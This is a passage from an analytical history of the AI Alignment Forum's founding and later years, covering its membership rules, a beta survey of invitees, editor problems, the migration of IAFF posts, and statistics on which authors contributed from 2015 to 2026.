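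MIRI no longer controlled admission alone. The developers planned to let one moderator each from MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind invite people, because researchers there knew the field better than the developers did. They had not confirmed the four moderators when the site launched. Researchers outside these organisations could apply through a short form, which the developers suggested for regular LessWrong contributors with good work to show and for full-time researchers in neighbouring fields.

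This arrangement made the forum less dependent on one institute's view of alignment, but people at the four organisations were more likely to know someone who could invite them. Unknown researchers had to attract attention on LessWrong or rely on the form. The developers recommended starting on LessWrong, where people with no connection to the established groups had contributed before.

According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the membership was still about the same size in August 2021, and admission was "very selective". Working on alignment professionally did not guarantee admission, and usually several members had to be excited about a person's work first. The bar was high partly because every member could promote other people's writing, so each new member gained some control over what the forum published.

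By then the developers had added another way for non-members to contribute to the Alignment Forum. *Welcome & FAQ!* explained that they could submit posts and comments on the Forum itself and would get a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation if the submission was rejected. The submission appeared on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever the outcome. Under the 2018 rules, by contrast, an author whose LessWrong post nobody promoted might never find out whether a member had read it.

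### What the first invitees wanted

The developers surveyed everyone they had invited to the beta and received 34 replies. They asked people to imagine a forum with one new post a day and say how often they would want to see each kind of content. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 meant once every three or four months, 3 meant once every month or two, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts.

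| Kind of content | Average score |
|---|---|
| New theoretical research typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine learning research typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, assumptions and agendas | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work on interesting subjects with an uncertain link to alignment | 3.5 |
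| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Interesting technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Typical forecasts about artificial general intelligence | 2.2 |

The high score for machine learning research supports the decision to widen the scope, since the invitees wanted almost as much of it as theory. They also wanted regular discussion of why people pursued one agenda instead of another, whereas the IAFF had excluded most debate about whether MIRI's agenda was worth pursuing.

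The averages are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. Suppose half the respondents chose 5 for some kind of post, which meant a third of all posts, or about ten a month, and half chose 3. The average answer would be 4, which meant two to four posts a month, but the average number of posts they wanted would be more than five. The developers gave only the averages, so readers can't tell how much the respondents disagreed.

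Another question was whether the connection with LessWrong would make people contribute more or less to the Alignment Forum. Answers ran from 0 to 6, with 3 meaning no difference. The mean was 3.7 and the median 3, and only one answer was below 3. If all 34 people answered, at least 17 must have chosen exactly 3, and at most 16 expected to contribute more. Those 16 or fewer must have averaged at least 4.5 to produce the overall mean. A sizeable minority therefore expected the connection to make them contribute more.

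The respondents also predicted how much they would write, and their predictions added up to 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, or about one post every five weeks and one comment every 11 days from each person. That would be nearly seven posts a week, more than twice the IAFF's 2015 average of 2.7. The developers said they would check the predictions after a year.

However, the survey covered only people the organisers had already chosen to invite. It left out those who could not post on the Alignment Forum, who were the people most affected by its connection to LessWrong. The survey therefore cannot show whether the membership rules discouraged other researchers, or whether newcomers found LessWrong a useful way in. The preferences also depended partly on who was invited, and a list with more machine learning researchers might have reversed the top two places in the table.

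The survey may not represent all the invitees either. The developers did not say how many people failed to reply, and those who replied may have been keener on the project than the rest. The predictions were also easy to make, and respondents lost nothing if they were wrong.

### Objections during the beta

Some LessWrong readers disliked the new ranks. One complained of "even more explicit status stratification", because only people approved by moderators received the omega symbol that marked Alignment Forum karma. The reader asked the developers to at least hide the difference from people without the symbol. The IAFF had ranks too, but on a separate site that most LessWrong readers could ignore. The new ranks appeared on LessWrong itself, beside everyone's ordinary scores.

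The same reader saw the appeal of making LessWrong a collection of specialist sections, and wanted an option to hide the alignment posts. Someone replied that GreaterWrong now had a separate view for the Alignment Forum. This gave people like Kosoy the filter they wanted, but it did not change the omega symbols. Another commenter hoped everyone would eventually be able to invent their own karma scores, so that the Alignment Forum would be one of many ways to filter LessWrong.

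A former IAFF author had more trouble with the mathematics. On the IAFF, authors typed equations as plain text in LaTeX, the standard notation for mathematical writing, and put dollar signs around them. This author could therefore write an essay in a separate program and copy it over with little effort. The new editor turned each equation into an object, and the author reported several faults:

- If an equation contained only definitions of new symbols, it became invisible and the author could not edit it again.
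- A copied equation stayed linked to the original. Changing one also changed the other, but the author could not see this until after saving.
- The search function did not find text inside equations.
- Equations could lose their formatting when the author copied a whole passage.

The linked equations made the author "doubt [their] sanity for a moment". The author also expected to reuse parts of the essays in papers, and copying each equation separately would take much longer.

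Habryka had not seen the linked equations before, and warned that they might be hard to fix because the editor relied on an outside library. He suggested a workaround for the copying problem and said the team was adding LaTeX to its plain-text editor. Exactly a month after the beta opened, *LW Update 2018-08-10* (2018) reported that the site had a new text processor, which followed the conventions of a program called Pandoc and let authors once again put single dollar signs around equations. To avoid confusion with prices, the processor ignored a pair of dollar signs if a number came right after the second one.

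The IAFF had also used Pandoc's conventions, so the update restored much of what IAFF authors had lost. These problems mattered more to them than to most LessWrong users, who rarely wrote equations. Making long proofs harder to publish could have driven away some of the IAFF's most productive authors.

### Moving the old posts

Habryka announced at the launch that the IAFF would close over the following weeks. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to import all the IAFF's content and redirect its old links to the new site. Habryka said that every contributor should have received an email about importing their work, and invited anyone who had not to contact the team.

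The addresses of the imported posts suggest that they were copied on launch day. The addresses appear to contain identifiers in a standard format from the database program MongoDB, in which the first eight characters record when the identifier was created. Here those characters are 5bd75cc5, which converts to 19:17 Coordinated Universal Time on 29 October 2018.

Some contributors evidently did not claim their work after the emails went out, since the archive still has posts under numbered accounts such as IAFF-User-309. Readers cannot always tell who wrote these posts.

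The forwarding mattered because many later posts on decision theory linked to the IAFF. Hebbar later pointed out in *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* that the old links had stopped working, and a LessWrong developer replied that something had probably gone wrong in the previous few months. For example, a link to item 32 on the IAFF led to a missing page on the Alignment Forum instead of "Exploiting EDT", a post about flaws in evidential decision theory. The LessWrong team repaired the forwarding, including links to individual comments.

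## Late 2018 to 2026: who took part after the move

No published count compares the IAFF's last twelve months with the Alignment Forum's first twelve, so the table uses shorter periods of equal length. It compares IAFF posts from 4–25 December 2015 and 1–16 December 2016 with alignment posts from the same dates in 2018. The 2018 count draws on GreaterWrong's list of the 50 highest-scoring posts on the shared site that December, and on other listings that add a few lower-scoring posts.

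| | IAFF, 4–25 Dec 2015 | Shared site, 4–25 Dec 2018 | IAFF, 1–16 Dec 2016 | Shared site, 1–16 Dec 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Authors | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Top author's share | 17% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Top three | 50% | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| Top five | 75% | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Effective number of authors | 7.2 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| MIRI staff share | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

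The 2018 figures could be too high or too low. They miss most low-scoring posts, but they may include some that appeared only on LessWrong, because the listings do not show which posts reached the Alignment Forum.

Participation in December 2018 looks about the same as in December 2015 and far higher than in December 2016, so whether it rose after the move depends on the baseline year. The last days before the move don't give a clear baseline either, because several IAFF regulars were already publishing on LessWrong.

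The authors had changed much more. Of the eight people who posted between 4 and 25 December 2018, only Stuart Armstrong is among the known IAFF authors. The others included Wei Dai, John Wentworth, Jan Kulveit and Andreas Stuhlmüller. Dai had already worked on the subject, having helped to develop updateless decision theory before the IAFF existed. MIRI's staff wrote none of the posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky published three essays that month, but they were about transhumanism and professional ethics.

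### The old subject on its own

Only two of the ten posts from 4–25 December 2018 were clearly about the decision theory and logic that had dominated the IAFF. GreaterWrong (2018) lists a question by Chris Leong about logical counterfactuals and a short post by the user Gurkenglas on the "5-and-10" problem, in which a spurious proof leads an agent to take 5 dollars instead of 10. Neither author is among the known IAFF contributors.

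These posts have 25 and 5 points, too few for the month's top 50, so the count probably missed others like them. Agent foundations was certainly an active subject that autumn. When the Alignment Forum left beta, MIRI's newsletter listed six recent posts from it, and at least four were about decision theory, logic or oracles. But most of the new contributors in the December sample wrote about subjects such as human values and AI safety in general. They are better evidence that the forum covered more subjects than that more people took part in agent foundations.

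### Twenty-eight posts in a day

A single event would have badly distorted a comparison that included July 2018. On 10 July, when the beta opened, everyone attending MIRI's Summer Fellows Program had the whole day to write up ideas for the new forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* lists the 28 posts that resulted. The IAFF would have taken about nine weeks to publish that many at its average rate in 2016.

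One LessWrong reader asked whether the sudden increase in posts came from imports or was normal for the new site. An organiser replied that it was neither, and called the day "an exciting one-off thing". It was meant to get participants used to sitting down and turning an idea into a post. The organisers hadn't expected so many posts, because the previous year's programme had produced about two.

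Some readers thought the organisers should have spread the posts out, because so many at once were hard to digest and each would get less discussion. The organisers had wanted the fellows to read and comment on each other's work straight away, but this happened less than they had hoped.

GreaterWrong lists 25 authors for the 28 posts. Linda Linsefors wrote three, a user called komponisto wrote two, and the others wrote one each. The effective number of authors is 21.8, compared with 6.9 for the IAFF sample. But a programme that gives everyone the same day to write will produce about one post per person, so the higher number is weak evidence of how posts were divided in an ordinary month.

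The day's posts also show why employment alone is a poor test of who counts as an outsider. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, the only authors known to be on MIRI's staff, wrote 7 per cent of them, so by that test the other 93 per cent came from outside MIRI. But everyone who wrote those posts was attending a MIRI programme. That makes them affiliated outside authors under the definition used here, so none of the day's posts came from an unaffiliated author.

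Garrabrant's and Demski's two posts have 59 of the 197 comments in the listing, or 30 per cent. Readers presumably paid more attention to names they knew, though both posts were also about basic questions of probability and decision-making that interest many people.

Only four of the 25 authors are known to have posted on the IAFF: Garrabrant, Demski, Nisan Stiennon and Alex Mennen. Most of the rest had probably not posted about alignment on a forum before, although some may have used numbered IAFF accounts.

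Several continued in the field. CHAI (2018) listed Linsefors, Mennen and Evan Hubinger among MIRI's participants at a workshop for research interns in August 2018. Daniel Filan had written about making machine learning systems easier to understand, and GreaterWrong has another post by Filan on transparency from August 2019.

MIRI's events could also help people become members of the new site. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator recalled approving three or four old applications shortly before a blogging day for MIRI's summer fellows. The administrator named three usual routes to membership: writing good comments that members promoted, being known for good alignment work, and attending an event whose participants the administrators thought should get access. The last two routes favoured people with contacts in the field.

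### The invitees' forecast

The 34 people who answered the AI Alignment Forum's beta survey expected to write a total of 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day. The site's August 2021 guide repeated their preferences about content but left out this forecast.

According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments since 2018. About 1,020 days passed between the launch and mid-August 2021, so the forum averaged roughly 2.0 posts and 8.8 comments a day, well above the forecast.

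The 2,000 posts may include imported ones. At its 2015 pace, the IAFF would have published about 500 posts between November 2014 and June 2018. Without those, the Alignment Forum's average would be about 1.5 posts a day. The average would fall to the forecast only if nearly 1,000 of the posts were older ones, which is possible only if the developers also copied many posts from LessWrong. The forecast for comments was almost certainly too low, because more than half of the sampled IAFF posts have no comments.

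The comparison can't show whether the 34 respondents accurately predicted how much they would write, because several hundred people contributed to the totals. The respondents may have written less than they expected while others made up the difference. The first two months wouldn't have been a fair test either, because the developers planned to publish about one post a day from the launch series for six to eight weeks. The series alone would have met the forecast for posts.

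The guide also gives the best evidence that the link with LessWrong widened participation. It put the membership at 50 to 100, compared with the several hundred contributors. Even if "several hundred" meant only 200, at least half the contributors were not current members. Some were presumably former IAFF authors whose work the developers had imported, but only about 21 IAFF names are known. Most of the others must have reached the site because someone promoted one of their posts or comments. But one promoted comment is enough to count someone as a contributor, so many may have taken part only briefly.

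### How concentrated the research stayed

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed published analysis of the site's authors. The researchers collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts on 21 March 2022, along with several hundred research preprints. A language model converted each article's title and opening into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm sorted the articles into five groups by similarity. The researchers chose a name for each group by looking at its leading authors, then checked the names against the most common words.

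| Group | Articles | Most frequent author | Top five authors' articles, as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong, 154 | 45% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Sergey Levine, 55 | 29% |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong, 54 | 25% |
| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo, 21 | 18% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt, 20 | 13% |

This report's percentages, calculated from the published author totals, are slightly too high where leading authors wrote together, because a joint article counts once for each of them. Even so, alignment foundations, the group closest to the IAFF's subject, was clearly the most concentrated. Kirchner and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has written the same number of articles and approaches 1 when one person has written nearly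 all of them.

The top three authors in that group were Armstrong, Garrabrant (95 articles) and Demski (94), all of whom had been regulars on the IAFF. Wentworth was fourth with 57, and the pseudonymous author Diffractor was fifth with 44. Diffractor had taken part in the 2018 writing day, as had Hubinger, who was third in the tool alignment group.

The top five authors wrote 71 per cent of the posts in the IAFF sample, so posting may have become somewhat less concentrated after the move. But the later group covers a much longer period, includes preprints and may contain imported IAFF posts by the same people. It is safer to conclude that foundations research still depended on a few prolific authors, while other kinds of alignment research were spread among more people.

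The forum's first invitees had wanted almost as much machine learning research as theory. Kirchner and colleagues found that applied work usually appeared as preprints, while the forum, despite its wider scope, attracted most of the theory. Still, about half of the people in another 2022 survey called the forum their main platform for sharing research, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*.

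### What the IAFF's regulars did next

The authors who had written most on the IAFF generally kept writing, but not always on the same problems.

| Author | Posts in the IAFF sample | Later activity |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | 12 | Wrote mainly about human values and preferences; returned to oracles in June 2019 |
| Scott Garrabrant | 6 | Co-wrote *Embedded Agency*; 95 articles on foundations by March 2022 |
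| Vanessa Kosoy | 6 | Kept developing a mathematical theory of learning agents; still posting in September 2026 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 3 | Posted on agents' strategic behaviour in June 2023 |
| Abram Demski | 3 | Kept writing on agent foundations; left MIRI in 2024 and was still posting in November 2025 |
| Jessica Taylor | 3 | Posted on coordination games in July 2018, then on broader subjects |
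| Paul Christiano | 1 | Concentrated on his own approach to alignment; 29 articles on value alignment by March 2022 |

Armstrong returned to oracles in "Self-confirming prophecies, and simplified Oracle designs", which GreaterWrong dates to 28 June 2019. He had worked on the same problem in 2015, when he posted about oracles that don't manipulate their users. By August 2019 he was publishing simple models of how to combine a person's partial preferences.

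In November 2021, Kosoy also returned to one of MIRI's original problems with a "formal theory of naturalized induction", which readers have filed under *Agent Foundations* on GreaterWrong. Few outsiders had written directly about naturalized induction on the IAFF.

Some early contributors changed roles or subjects. In July 2018 Vladimir Slepnev announced the third-round winners of a prize for alignment research. Kaj Sotala, who had linked to work on corrigibility in 2015, wrote about psychology in December 2018. Sam Eisenstat was still writing technical posts in July 2026, eleven years after the first counterexample.

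Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Patrick LaVictoire do not appear as authors in any of these later listings. The listings cover only parts of each year, so all three may have posted at other times. Fallenstein and Soares were already missing from the sampled periods of 2015 and 2016, so the 2018 move is unlikely to explain their absence.

### What else could explain the changes

MIRI's growing secrecy is an obvious reason its employees might have posted less. In its review of 2017, MIRI wrote that since early that year it had increasingly withheld research results, which reduced its public output. It was also starting projects that relied more on programming and experiments. The policy began more than a year before the Alignment Forum opened, so a fall in MIRI's share of posts after the move is not evidence that the new site discouraged MIRI's staff from posting.

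MIRI continued some public work under the policy. It rated its public progress each year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Its rating for decision theory stayed at 3 from 2015 to 2017. For the group of problems that included logical uncertainty, the rating fell from 5 in 2016 to 2 in 2017, as MIRI had predicted that March. For problems about building trustworthy successors and getting systems to do what people want, the rating stayed at 4. Secrecy may have contributed to the drop, but a research team can also have a slower year after a breakthrough like logical induction.

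MIRI's secrecy policy did not cover outside authors, which makes them a useful comparison. Armstrong and Kosoy, who had never joined the staff, kept writing. This fits the idea that secrecy reduced MIRI's share of posts, but Garrabrant and Demski, who worked at MIRI, also stayed prolific. The available counts cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of individual employees changing projects.

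LessWrong's recovery is another possible cause. Habryka writes in *Lightcone Infrastructure* that the site was nearly dead by 2016 because of outdated software and too little moderation, and that he began rebuilding it in 2017. So when the Alignment Forum opened, it could draw on a site that was already improving for other reasons. Kosoy complained in June 2018 that IAFF authors were moving to LessWrong, which suggests that some of the shift would have happened even without the Alignment Forum. Scores and comment totals don't help isolate this effect, because they combine the reactions of Alignment Forum members and other readers.

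The growth of the field probably explains much of the increase in contributors. Kirchner and colleagues first found that the number of preprints fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. They suspected that their collection was missing recent papers, so they trained a program to distinguish alignment preprints from the other AI preprints they cited. After using it to search for missing papers, they found that preprints had increased about as fast as forum posts. Preprints did not depend on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum's rules, so the new site may not have caused the increase in posts.

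However, the program selected which preprints to add, and it made mistakes. The researchers' starting figure of fewer than 20 articles in 2017 is also questionable, because MIRI counted 139 forum posts in 2015. A comparison that leaves out most of the IAFF's work exaggerates the growth after 2018.

The writing day and the launch series are the easiest causes to separate because their authors and dates are known. The sample from 1–16 December 2018 contains no writing-day posts, but three of its ten posts appear to belong to the launch series, two by Rohin Shah and one by Stuhlmüller. Without those three, seven posts by five authors remain, still more than the IAFF had on those dates in 2016.

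### Membership rules since 2021

The guide that sets out the AI Alignment Forum's membership rules dates from August 2021, so its estimate of the number of members may be out of date. An independent board, which includes representatives from major alignment organisations, oversees important decisions about the site.

The guide introduced a review system for non-members' work, which addressed part of an earlier complaint. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a researcher objected to the administrators' slow responses and worried that access to the community was unfair. An administrator replied that messages sent through the site's chat button usually got an answer within a day. The researcher had sent requests through an intermediary instead. The administrator also said the team was "very unlikely to accept almost any applications" for membership.

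Under the review system, non-members know when to expect a decision on a post. They can also follow their pending submissions on their profile pages, according to Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success*. This makes publication more predictable but doesn't make membership easier to get.

A reader pointed out in a comment under the guide that its recommended reading included nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. An administrator agreed that the list needed updating.

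### Who writes on agent foundations now

By 2026 more people were writing about agent foundations than in the IAFF sample. The table uses 31 posts from January to 18 September 2026 that readers had filed under agent foundations in GreaterWrong's archive. Each has at least 10 points and one named author. The count leaves out three posts without exactly one named author and 18 posts with 3 points or fewer.

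| | IAFF sample, Dec 2015–Dec 2016 | Agent foundations sample, Jan–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42 | 31 |
| Authors | 14 | 22 |
| Authors with one post | 7 | 18 |
| Top author's share | 29% | 13% |
| Top three | 57% | 35% |
| Top five | 71% | 45% |
| Effective number of authors | 6.9 | 15.3 |

Posts were therefore spread much more evenly, even though the 2026 sample is smaller. The rules explain part of the difference, because anyone could post on LessWrong and the sample includes posts that may never have reached the Alignment Forum. Readers also apply the label loosely, so the sample includes a post about OpenAI's Astra model and some announcements.

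Kosoy and Cole Wyeth wrote four posts each, more than anyone else. Wyeth works on AIXI, the model of an ideal agent that a critic of the IAFF had dismissed in 2015. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez wrote three posts, including one on ideas that follow from logical induction. Kosoy and Eisenstat, the only authors in the sample known to have posted on the IAFF, together wrote 16 per cent of the posts.

The field had also become less dependent on MIRI for training and meetings. Kosoy advertised mentoring programmes, and Alex Altair ran fellowships through a group called Dovetail. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with about 35 places. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had written the earliest of the 28 posts from MIRI's 2018 writing day.
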